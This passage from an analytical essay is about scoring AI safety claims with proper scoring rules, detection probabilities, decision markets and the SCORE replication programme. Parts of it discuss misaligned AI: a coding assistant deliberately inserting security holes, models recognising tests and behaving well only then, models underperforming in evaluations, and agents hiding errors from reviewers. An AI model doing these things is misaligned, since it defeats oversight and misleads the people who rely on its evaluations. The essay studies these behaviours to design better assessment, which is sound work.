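A funder could skip recording claims and give prizes years later for claims or methods that turned out well. These retroactive prizes can reward work whose value nobody foresaw, and they need no contract with the author at the start. But they seldom penalize anyone for being wrong. If a prize of 100 goes to every safety claim that proves true, an author with ten claims, each with a 10% chance, expects to earn 100, risks nothing, and has no reason to admit that the chance is 10%.

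Prizes for only the best few forecasters also distort forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true odds and competed against 30 others. By misreporting on two questions, that player raised their chance of finishing in the top three from 13.5% to 17.3%. A lottery can reduce the incentive to misreport if better scores earn more tickets.

A funder who wants to keep the prize could restrict it to claims with a record and pay 100 × (0.25 − Brier loss), so that a report of 0.5 earns nothing. A report of 0.9 then earns 24 if the claim is true and costs 56 if it is false. The author who gives the claim a 10% chance would now lose 48 on average by reporting 0.9, and earn 16 on average by honestly reporting 0.1. The funder would need a deposit to collect the 56, and could use the held-back part of a grant.

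## Safety claims that can be refuted but never confirmed

One proven lie would refute the claim "This model will never lie to its developers about its goals", but no number of years without a proven lie would confirm it. Many safety verdicts depend on this kind of *one-sided* evidence.

One-sided evidence can still be strong. Its strength depends on the *detection probability*, d, the chance that someone refutes a false claim within the scoring period.

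### What a clean record is worth

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if one existed. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that a claim gains credibility by passing such a test. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) gives the other half of Mayo's principle, that a pass is poor evidence if the method was "practically incapable of finding flaws".

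*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. A company wants to know whether its coding assistant will deliberately write code with security holes. The company starts at even odds that the assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, independently each time. It runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code. A misaligned assistant would pass them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000.

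The calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software recognised an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. If a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test, d would be zero and a million clean results would leave the odds at one to one. If there is only a 10% chance that a misaligned assistant recognises tests and behaves well in them, the probability of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests is still about 9%, and more tests of the same kind will hardly lower it. Models can also hide what they are able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have seen models underperform during evaluations.

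Google DeepMind has published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case relies heavily on behavioural tests to support the claim that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines how strongly those test results support a claim of inability. It also calls for the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacks. When a claim can be refuted but never confirmed, its record also needs to state what observations would refute it.

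### Two tempting ways to score, and what they reward

Take an illustration with invented numbers. An author believes a safety claim with probability p = 0.7. If the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that someone will show it, so d = 0.2. The chance of a refutation is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the chance that the claim survives is

1 − (1 − p)d = 0.94

Suppose the scorer counts a claim as true unless someone refutes it. Out of 100 claims like this one, 70 would be true, 6 would be refuted and 24 would be false without anyone knowing, so the scorer would record 94 as true. An author who reports probability q has an expected Brier loss of 0.94(1 − q)² + 0.06q², which is lowest at q = 0.94. The author therefore does best by forecasting whether anyone will find an error, although the reader wants to know whether there is one. An author who reported 0.94 each time would look perfectly calibrated,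 even though only 70 of the claims were true.

Suppose instead that the scorer ignores surviving claims and scores only the refuted ones. The expected loss is then 0.06q², which is lowest at q = 0, so authors would do best to call every claim certainly false, whatever they believed.

### The corrected charge

The scorer needs one penalty for a surviving claim and another for a refuted one, chosen so that the author's expected penalty equals what it would be if the truth always became known. S(q, true) and S(q, false) denote the ordinary losses.

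A true claim always survives, so the charge for survival must be S(q, true). A false claim also survives with probability 1 − d, and its author then pays that same small charge. The charge for a refutation, B, has to make up the difference:

d × B + (1 − d) × S(q, true) = S(q, false)

Solving for B gives the full rule:

- claim not refuted: S(q, true)
- claim refuted: [S(q, false) − (1 − d) × S(q, true)] / d

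With the Brier loss, an author who reports 0.7 receives a loss of 0.09 if the claim survives and (0.49 − 0.8 × 0.09) / 0.2 = 2.09 if someone refutes it. The expected loss is 0.94 × 0.09 + 0.06 × 2.09 = 0.21, the same as if the truth were always revealed. Reporting 0.94 gives a loss of 0.0036 if the claim survives and 4.40 if it is refuted, for an expected loss of 0.268. The author minimizes expected loss by reporting 0.7.

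The correction works with any proper scoring rule. It is a special case of the surrogate scoring rules in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018). These rules score a report against a noisy stand-in for the truth whose error rates are known.

Legal scholars have long discussed a similar idea: if an offender has a one-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty should be four times the harm. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) traces this "multiplier principle" to Beccaria and Bentham, and credits the economist Gary Becker with its modern prominence. Multiplying alone isn't enough for scoring. If the scorer multiplied the loss on refuted claims by five and still treated surviving claims as true, the author in the example would do best by reporting 0.76. The corrected charge also allows for the false claims that survive.

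### Large penalties and small pockets

The charge for a refuted claim grows roughly as 1/d. With the Brier loss it comes to (2q − 1)/d + (1 − q)².

| Detection probability d | Charge if refuted, report 0.7 | Charge if refuted, report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| 0.2 | 2.09 | 4.01 |
| 0.05 | 8.09 | 16.01 |
| 0.01 | 40.09 | 80.01 |

Rare, large charges make a short record hard to interpret. An honest author with 20 claims like the one in the example has a 29% chance of seeing none refuted, which would give an average charge of 0.09. Two refutations would raise the average to 0.29. The variance is almost seven times what it would be if every claim were eventually shown to be true or false, so a scorer needs almost seven times as many claims to judge the author equally well.

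Authors may also be unable to cover the full penalty. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. If an author can lose at most M, and loses it only when someone refutes the claim, reporting a probability of 1 has an expected loss of M(1 − p)d. Reporting p honestly has an expected loss of p(1 − p), so the author prefers honesty only if M is greater than p/d, which is 3.5 in the example.

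If a funder pays 100 for a safety assessment and charges 40 per unit of loss, an author with a loss of 3.5 owes 140, which is more than the fee. The funder could lower the rate to 8 per unit, so that the largest possible loss, 5, costs the author 40. Honest reporting would still be best for the author, but exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.94 would cost only about 0.46 on average. Alternatively, a laboratory could cover its authors' losses, as an insurer would. Shavell found that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when the insurer can't see how careful the client is, so the laboratory would have to check the work.

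Another approach keeps the charges small from the start. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) deal with forecasts of when something will happen, where observation may stop before it does. They work out what each forecast implies about the data observers can see, then score that. For a safety claim, a report of q implies a refutation with probability (1 − q)d. The scorer applies the Brier loss to that probability, so no charge exceeds 1, and the best report is still 0.7. But reports of 0.7 and 0.94 now imply refutation chances of 6% and 1.2%, which are so close that exaggerating raises the average charge by only 0.0023. If the scorer instead shrinks the corrected charge until it never exceeds 1, exaggerating raises the average by 0.012. That is still small, but it is five times larger, so the shrunken charge is the better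 choice here.

The corrected charge has a loophole at low reports. When d is 0.2, an author who reports 0 on a claim that someone refutes gets a charge of −4, which is a reward. This is fair to an author who honestly doubts the claim, but a dishonest author could publish a claim they know to be false, report 0 and give the refutation to a friend. The scorer can close the loophole by never letting a charge fall below zero. With d at 0.2, authors who believe their claim with probability below 0.47 would then all report about 0.47, and everyone else would still report honestly. Losing the differences between those low reports is tolerable, because nobody should release a model on the basis of a safety claim reported at 0.47.

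### Estimating the detection probability

The scorer has to put a number on d, and a wrong number distorts the reports. If the scorer uses d but the author believes the real detection probability is d*, the author's best report is

q = 1 − (1 − p) × d*/d

Suppose the scorer assumes a 0.2 probability that a false claim will be detected. An author who believes the claim with probability 0.7 will report 0.85 if they put the chance of detection at 0.1, and 0.4 if they put it at 0.4. Craswell makes the same point about fines, where deterrence depends on the offender's own estimate of the probability of being caught.

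One way to estimate d is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing an error would have been about 1 in 6,500. The actual rate of 7 in 100 means that the systems tend to miss the same errors, so adding reviewers of the same kind raises d less than their separate scores suggest.

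The result also depends heavily on the reviewer and the type of error, so a single d for "AI review" would be wrong for almost every claim. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) injected 357 errors into 30 astrophysics and machine-learning preprints. With a one-sentence prompt to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors but only 22% of the misrepresented citations.

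Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Litvak calls this the most important limitation of the psychology study, because nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. The difference is probably larger for safety claims, because a reviewer can find a wrong percentage by reading the paper, but a model's hidden goal may leave no trace in it. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder exercise where one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to catch them with an agent's help. This would probably give a lower d than randomly placed errors would, and a more relevant one if training teaches agents to make mistakes that reviewers miss.

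Reviewers can also be wrong about an error. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker of published AI papers found 60% of 90 injected mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in a separate set of papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. Even a confirmed mistake may not refute a paper's main claim. If judges wrongly refuted just 2% of true claims, the author in the example would do best by reporting 0.63 instead of 0.7. The scorer would therefore have to estimate that rate too and use Liu and Chen's general formula.

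Retraction times for past papers are a second source of estimates. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites earlier findings that journals took about two years to retract papers with honest mistakes and 28 to 40 months to retract those involving misconduct. In the data behind *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (2023), 90% of retractions came within ten years of publication, and the slowest took 30 years.

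These figures cover only errors that somebody caught. Suppose 1,000 papers make false claims and journals eventually retract 100 of them, 90 within ten years. Then 90% of the retractions come within ten years, but d over that period is only 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. A scorer can therefore use retractions to estimate how detection is spread over time, but needs another source, such as planted errors, to estimate the share of errors that anyone ever catches.

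### Choosing claims that nobody will refute

An author who knows the scorer's d can look for a claim that is harder to refute than the scorer thinks. The author might restrict access to the model, choose wording that no single incident would contradict, or propose tests that the model can recognise. If the scorer uses 0.2 for every claim, an author who thinks a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true, but only a 0.02 chance of being detected if false, can report 0.97, so safety verdicts would look most confident where testing was weakest.

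Craswell describes the same weakness in legal penalties. When the chance of punishment depends on how the offender behaves, a multiplier of 1/d works only if courts set it case by case, and few legal systems do. US antitrust law, for example, triples the damages. Craswell shows that other penalties, often lower ones, can also deter optimally. One reason is that more serious offences are often easier to detect, so offenders can lower their chance of punishment by behaving better. Scorers can't count on this for safety claims, because the most dangerous models may be the best at avoiding detection.

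The scorer should therefore set d separately for each claim, with outsiders estimating it from the planned tests before the author reports a probability. The author shouldn't supply the estimate because, when Jonkers and colleagues compared scoring methods, those that took their correction from the forecast being scored sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one.

Some claims should not be scored. An author who can lose at most 5 has no incentive to report 0.9 honestly unless d is at least 0.9/5, or 0.18. A funder who wants to score such claims must first pay for a more thorough search for flaws, for instance by choosing some claims at random for intensive testing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI research offers only weak incentives to break published results, and recommends that alignment researchers reward independent audits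 at least as highly as original discoveries.

### Does long survival count for anything?

Medical statisticians have a similar problem with cancer trials. When a trial ends, some of the patients who have not relapsed are cured, while others will relapse later. Statisticians call all of these patients *censored* because no one has yet observed whether they will relapse. An unrefuted claim is also censored, and true claims are like the cured patients because they will never be refuted.

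*Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) gives the standard formula for the share still free of relapse at time t:

S(t) = η + (1 − η) × Sₐ(t)

Here η is the share of patients who are cured, and Sₐ(t) is the share of the others who have not relapsed by time t. For claims, η is the share that are true, and Sₐ(t) is the share of false claims not yet refuted by time t, which is 1 − d. With 70% true and d = 0.2, the formula gives the 0.94 from the example.

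Other combinations also give 0.94. For example, 94% of claims survive if 40% are true and d is 0.1, or if 94% are true and reviewers catch every false one, so the survival rate alone can't distinguish these cases. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) warns that a trial that ends too early may overestimate the share of cured patients. It recommends following patients until nearly everyone who is going to relapse has done so, and *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) adds that researchers must check separately for each study whether follow-up was long enough. The equivalent for safety claims would be testing until d is close to 1.

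Surviving one round of weak testing should raise confidence in a claim only slightly. If a claim has a probability of 0.7 and testing has a 20% chance of exposing it if it is false (d = 0.2), survival raises the probability to 0.7/0.94, or 0.74, by Bayes' rule. Ten years of survival raise it to 0.96 if testers find new ways to attack the claim every year, each with an independent 20% chance of exposing it if it is false, but the probability stays at 0.74 if they repeat the same tests.

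Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study the case where the assessor can't rule out that each test largely repeats the last. They calculate the lowest confidence in a program's reliability that is consistent with what the assessor knew beforehand. In some cases, further testing without a failure eventually lowers this minimum, and a perfect record can support less confidence than a record with some failures. One explanation is that an assessor would also expect a perfect record if the tests were largely repeats. Similarly, a safety claim may go unrefuted for ten years only because everyone kept trying the same attack.

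The corrected charge for a surviving claim is S(q, true), whether the claim has lasted a month or a decade. Serious testing lowers the charge for a refuted claim. If the scorer plans ten years of independent attacks, d rises from 0.2 to 0.89, and the charge for a refuted claim reported at 0.7 falls from 2.09 to 0.54. The scorer has to use the d for the whole planned period, even if the refutation comes in the first year.

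A scorer could instead settle an unrefuted claim at its probability, updated for having survived so far. A report of 0.9 would then be charged 0.21 if that probability was 0.74, and 0.05 if it was 0.96. But this method needs a starting probability, and the author will shift their report towards it. If the scorer starts at 0.5, the author in the example does best by reporting 0.52. When there is a decent estimate of d, the corrected charge is better because it needs no starting probability.

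Both methods can fail if testing stops for reasons related to whether the claim is true. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores are proper if when observation ends is independent of when the event would have happened, given what the scorer knows about the case. A developer who withdraws access as soon as testers come close to refuting the claim breaks that condition, so the proof no longer applies. Even when the condition holds, no score based on ten years of testing can distinguish a claim that would fail in year eleven from one that would never fail.

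## Conditional claims and random selection for testing

Many alignment claims are conditional, with the form "if someone uses method M on a model of size N, then X will happen." For example, the lie-detector researchers might register the claim that if a developer trains a model with more than a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to evade their probe, the probe will still catch 95% of the model's lies.

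The usual rule is that such a claim is void if its condition fails. If the condition holds, the scorer applies the Brier loss as normal. Let s be the probability that the condition holds, and p the author's probability for X in that case. The expected loss from reporting q is

s × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The factor s shrinks every possible loss equally, so the author still does best by reporting p.

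The scorer must exclude void claims from an author's average. If it gave each one a loss of zero, the claim would count as a perfect forecast, so authors could improve their records by writing claims about conditions that will never hold. Counting void claims as true would create the same incentive.

Voiding a claim when its condition fails gives authors little reason to be careful with claims whose conditions are unlikely. An author who believes 0.7 but reports 0.94 raises the expected loss by 0.058 if the condition is certain to hold, but by only 0.001 if it has a 2% chance. The scorer could multiply the loss by 50 to compensate, but would have to know that the chance was 2%. Some of the most important safety claims have conditions that developers try hard to avoid, such as the claim that a model would cause serious harm if it ran without monitoring.

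Authors can also influence whether the condition holds. Suppose they work for the developer and think their method has a 60% chance of working on a large model. They first try it on a small model, which exposes half of the failures, and drop any method that fails there. Out of 100 such methods, 60 work at full size, 20 fail at full size and 20 are dropped after the small trial. The authors get the best score by reporting 60/80, or 75%, and their record will look well calibrated. But another developer who skips the small trial and expects a 75% chance of success will be too optimistic, because without that trial the chance is still 60%.

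### A conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

The second developer has read a forecast of what will happen *when* people use the method as an estimate of what would happen *if* they used it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with mask mandates. Suppose forecasters estimate how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks for at least three months, and how many will die if it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates need not equal the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives could therefore honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

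Safeguards for AI models have the same problem if developers mostly use them on models they already consider risky. In this invented example, a safeguard halves every model's chance of a serious incident.

| | With the safeguard | Incidents | Without the safeguard | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models thought risky | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Models thought safe | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 36 (8%) |
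| All models | 450 | 82 (18%) | 550 | 76 (14%) |

The incident rate would be 12% if all 1,000 models had the safeguard and 24% if none did. But a well-informed forecaster would predict a rate of 18% for models with the safeguard and 14% for models without it. Both forecasts would score well, and a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that the safeguard does harm.

Authors can reduce the problem by naming the risk group in the claim. Among the models thought risky, the table gives the right comparison, 20% against 40%. This works only if the risk ratings reflect everything the developers know. If developers use the safeguard only on the worst of the risky models, that choice distorts the comparison again.

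Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. This is the right question for a policymaker, but if the government does not adopt the policy, no outcome can settle the answer. Karger and colleagues therefore score each forecaster against other forecasters' answers.

A scorer could draw lots to decide which conditional claims to test. If the claim "if M, then X" is drawn, the scorer would run method M on a model of size N and check whether X happens. The claim's author couldn't influence whether the condition is met, and whether it is met would be unrelated to whether the claim is true. A laboratory could test a safeguard the same way, by training 20 test copies of a model and randomly choosing ten to get the safeguard. Riskier copies would then be no more likely to get it than safer ones.

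### Why every option needs some chance of selection

A scorer with a small budget may prefer to use the forecasts to decide what to test. Researchers have studied this approach in *decision markets*, where people forecast the result of each option and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets, suggested voiding forecasts about the options not chosen.

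Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how this rewards lying. A manager wants to hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert reports 70% for A but pretends that B has only a 65% chance, the manager hires A, and the expert's expected reward for improving the forecast of A is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01, with the Brier loss.

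*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example. An expert believes that solar energy is a worse investment than wind, but does best by claiming that wind can't possibly make a profit, so that a company invests in solar.

Their central theorem is that a market can make honesty the single best strategy for every forecast only if every option has some chance of selection. Suppose the manager will never choose option K. Two experts who disagree only about K would then expect the same score from any given report, because nobody will observe K's outcome. If they were honest, they would give different reports, but no scoring rule can make each expert expect a strictly better score from their own honest report than from the other's.

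If every option has a chance of being selected, the scorer can restore the incentive to be honest by dividing each score by the selected option's probability of selection. If the manager hires the favourite with probability 0.95 and the other candidate with probability 0.05, the scorer multiplies scores for the unlikely hire by 20 and scores for the likely one by about 1.05. The expert's expected score for the forecast of A is now 0.01 whichever candidate is the favourite. Lying about B lowers the expert's expected score by (0.8 − 0.65)², or 0.0225, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

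The manager has to hire the worse candidate 5% of the time, and as that share shrinks toward zero, the largest possible payout grows without limit. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, studies AI systems that advise people and doubts that a human decision maker could commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, or would know the exact probabilities. These objections are much weaker when the action is testing a claim, because random selection may waste some money on testing an unimportant claim but doesn't force anyone to deploy an unsafe model.

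Some proposals avoid the lottery. Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and scoring each by how much it beats the average of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a more predictable option, because its rivals' scores rise equally. But the basic proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that a fixed decision rule can work if people report simultaneously, since they can't be sure which option the combined reports will favour. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) score forecasts against a proxy that is available whatever the decision, such as the decision maker's own private evidence. For safety claims, this brings back the problem of judging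 how far proxy results carry over to the real danger.

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used a decision market to choose which studies to repeat with new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* (2024), 162 social scientists traded shares in 41 experiments. The team repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two more chosen at random. The original results replicated for ten of the top 12 experiments and four of the bottom 12.

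The two random picks gave each of the other 17 experiments about a 12% chance of selection. Without random picks, a trader with good information about a mid-priced experiment would have had to push its price to an extreme to get it tested.

### Testing 5% of claims

Suppose a funder can afford to test only one claim in 20, and the tests are good enough to settle a claim either way. The scorer draws lots, multiplies the loss on each tested claim by 20 and charges nothing for the rest. An author who believes a claim with probability 0.7 and says so is charged 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 if testers pick the claim and it is true, and 20 × 0.49 = 9.8 if they pick it and it is false. The expected charge is

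0.05 × (0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 9.8) = 0.21

That is the same as if testers checked every claim, but the charges now vary far more because most are zero and a few are very large.

| Share of claims tested | Charge if tested and true | Charge if tested and false | Variance, compared with testing every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 2.45 | 10 |
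| 5% | 1.80 | 9.80 | 45 |
| 1% | 9.00 | 49.00 | 230 |

If each claim has a 5% chance of being picked for testing, a scorer needs 45 times as many claims to judge an author equally well. At that rate, an author with 20 claims has a 36% chance that testers pick none of them.

Part of this variation arises because the number of claims the lottery picks is random, and the scorer can remove that part by drawing a fixed number. For an author with 100 claims like this one, the average charge has a standard deviation of 0.12 if each claim has a separate 5% chance of being tested, and 0.08 if the scorer draws exactly five. Testing all 100 would reduce it to 0.02.

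If every claim has the same chance of being tested, honest reporting minimises the expected loss even without the multiplication. The multiplication matters because authors also care about other rewards. The author in the earlier example gains attention or funding worth 0.1 in Brier loss by raising a report from 0 to 1. If the scorer tests 5% of claims without multiplying, this author does best by reporting 1, whatever they believe. With the multiplication, they exaggerate by only 0.05.

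Dividing each tested claim's loss by its probability of being tested also lets the scorer test some claims more often than others. Suppose the scorer tests 10% of claims reported above 0.83 and 2% of the rest. Without the adjustment, an author who believes a claim with probability 0.9 can cut the expected loss from 0.009 to 0.002 by reporting 0.83. Multiplying losses by 10 in the first group and 50 in the second removes that incentive.

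Authors may be unable to pay a charge 20 times the usual size. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that traders can make the same forecasts by buying shares. If an option has a 5% chance of selection, a winning share in it pays $20 instead of $1. Traders pay for their shares in advance, so they can't lose more than they paid.

### SCORE: 3,000 forecasts and a few tests

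The largest trial of this approach was SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2019. It aimed to estimate how likely published claims in the social and behavioural sciences were to replicate. A claim counted as replicated if a repeat of the study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

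*Predicting replicability* describes earlier replication markets, whose contracts paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. SCORE planned to forecast about 3,000 claims and test about 5% of them, according to *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020). The public invitation, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), told forecasters that an independent team would randomly choose about 200 claims to test.

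Two teams collected human forecasts. One, repliCATS, had small groups hold structured discussions of each claim and combined their estimates. The other, Replication Markets, ran monthly rounds of about 300 claims, with a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading. The doctoral thesis *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the plan. Traders received 300 points a round to buy "Yes" and "No" shares. If testers picked a claim, a "Yes" share was worth one point if the claim replicated, and a "No" share was worth one point if it failed. If testers didn't pick the claim, both shares were worth nothing.

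Shares with such a small chance of paying out would normally be almost worthless, but traders lost any points they didn't invest, so they had no reason to save them. The team also concentrated the prize money on the tested claims. It planned to pay about $9,000 for each round of 300 claims, an average of $30 per claim. Because it expected testers to pick only ten claims per round for replication with new data, it would pay $900 for each of those.

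The team could pay the market prizes only after the replications. It paid the survey prizes at the end of each round, before anyone knew the outcomes, using a peer-prediction formula that scores each answer against other people's answers. For each batch of ten claims, the top four forecasters won $80, $40, $20 and $20. Forecasters therefore didn't have to wait years for every reward, but the survey prizes were based on estimated accuracy.

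A trader with a limited number of points does best to spend them on claims that testers are likely to pick. A separate team arranged the replications and was not supposed to tell Replication Markets which claims it had selected. Replication Markets asked forecasters which claims were more likely to be picked, and planned to check their guesses. Partway through, the programme broadened its definition of a replication to include tests on existing data that the original study had not used. From the sixth round, shares paid out on those tests too. Such a rule change can alter which claims count, so a scorer should apply it only to new claims, as Replication Markets did.

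The pandemic then delayed the replications, and Gordon finished the thesis in 2021 without any outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

### What the replications found

The main results came out in April 2026, more than six years after the first forecasts. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The replication rate was 49% when each paper counted equally and 55% when each claim did. The median effect was 0.10 in the replications and 0.25 in the original studies, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

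These figures depend heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 measures, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. A forecaster who said 50% for every claim would match the overall success rate under some measures but be far too optimistic or pessimistic under others. The programme avoided this problem for its forecasters by fixing the main criterion before they started.

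The selection was less random than the design called for. Tyner and colleagues sampled papers at random, but which of those papers were replicated depended on feasibility and on which researchers were available. They completed replications for 16% of the eligible psychology papers, but only 7% of those in political science. A scorer can correct for differences between fields by giving more weight to the fields that were tested less. Selection within a field is much harder to correct for. If studies that are easy to repeat are also more likely to replicate, the results will overstate the field's replication rate.

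Gordon and colleagues report that 226 people, before forecasting individual claims, estimated the overall replication rate at 49% on average, almost exactly the actual rate per paper. The forecasters also expected economics papers to replicate most often, and newer papers to replicate more often than older ones. Tyner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between fields or years, though some fields had fewer than 20 replicated papers, too few to rule out a real difference.

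Forecasts for individual claims were moderately accurate. Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked them against only 37 independent replications, about 1% of the claims forecast. The two human methods, Replication Markets and repliCATS, both had a median AUC of 0.76 (the AUROC measure from the lie-detector studies). Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the forecasts ranked the one that replicated higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the forecasts were treated as yes-or-no predictions, Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%.

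If about half of the 37 claims replicated, sampling error alone means the true AUC could be anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The forecasts were therefore very probably better than guessing, but the test was far too small to show which method was better.

### Machine forecasts

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated systems, which would have been much cheaper to run on thousands of papers. The developers designed the systems to predict human experts' assessments. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues report that the systems matched the spread of those assessments modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) notes that earlier studies of machine forecasts had been more encouraging.

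The Center, a nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, invited outside teams to predict replication results in its 2025 Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams received data from past replications and estimated the probability that each new claim would replicate. Answering 0.5 for every claim gives a Brier loss of 0.25, which was the baseline teams had to beat.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated: top fifth of forecasts | Replicated: bottom fifth |
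|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The second round improved greatly on the first, and the third kept most of that gain. The Center for Open Science attributes much of the third round's decline to poor calibration. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE and replicated 52% and 55% of the time. Those in the third came from a different project, on health behaviour, and replicated 46% of the time. Teams that had seen the earlier results may have expected too many claims to replicate.

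That can explain only a small part of the worst scores. A team that answered 0.55 for every claim in the third round would have had a loss of about 0.257, only slightly worse than 0.25. Teams with much higher losses must have been confident about the wrong claims. The comparison also uses each team's best model in each round, so all the results look somewhat better than they would if each team had chosen one model in advance.

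### What carries over to alignment

Repeating an alignment study may require a model that doesn't exist yet or one that only its developer can run, whereas a social scientist can usually repeat a study by recruiting new participants.

For claims about existing models, a lottery could work better than it did in SCORE. In the Anthropic fellows' study, applying a method to a small model took about half an hour. If repeating an experiment is usually that quick, a funder could test half of all such claims, and the variance would be only about three times what it would be if testers checked every one.

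For claims about future models, the scorer can register the claims now and randomly select which ones to test when a suitable model arrives. The authors wouldn't know which claims to prepare for, and the developer would have to agree to the tests before learning which ones were selected. Otherwise, the developer could refuse access for tests it expected to go badly, and feasibility would shape the sample much as it did in SCORE.

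Even a well-run lottery would measure the field's accuracy better than any one author's. Suppose researchers register 400 claims a year and a funder tests 20 of them at random. After five years, the 100 tests would be enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of the field's claims that are true. Nobody has such an estimate for alignment research today. But an author with ten claims would have a 60% chance of having none of them tested.

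Some tests can also refute a claim but not confirm it. If such a test has a 20% chance of exposing a false claim, the charge for a refuted claim reported at 0.7 is 2.09. Testing only 5% of claims, chosen at random, raises that charge to about 42. Few authors could pay that, so a funder would do better to test fewer claims more thoroughly.

The lottery doesn't work for claims that no responsible person would test, such as what a model would do if a developer released it with no safeguards. These claims have no chance of being selected, so by the decision-market theorem, voiding them gives authors no reason to be honest.

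Choosing claims at random for testing also doesn't make the arrival of a model random. A developer may build the trillion-parameter model only if the method worked on smaller ones, as in the example where a 60% chance of success looked like 75%. Choosing at random among the claims that apply to the finished model doesn't correct this, because the cases where the method failed on smaller models have already been excluded. The developer would have to commit to running the method on its next model whatever the early results. It is unlikely to run a method that those results suggest is dangerous, and a scorer would then have to rely on other people's judgement of what would have happened.

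## Peer prediction: scoring a report against other people's answers

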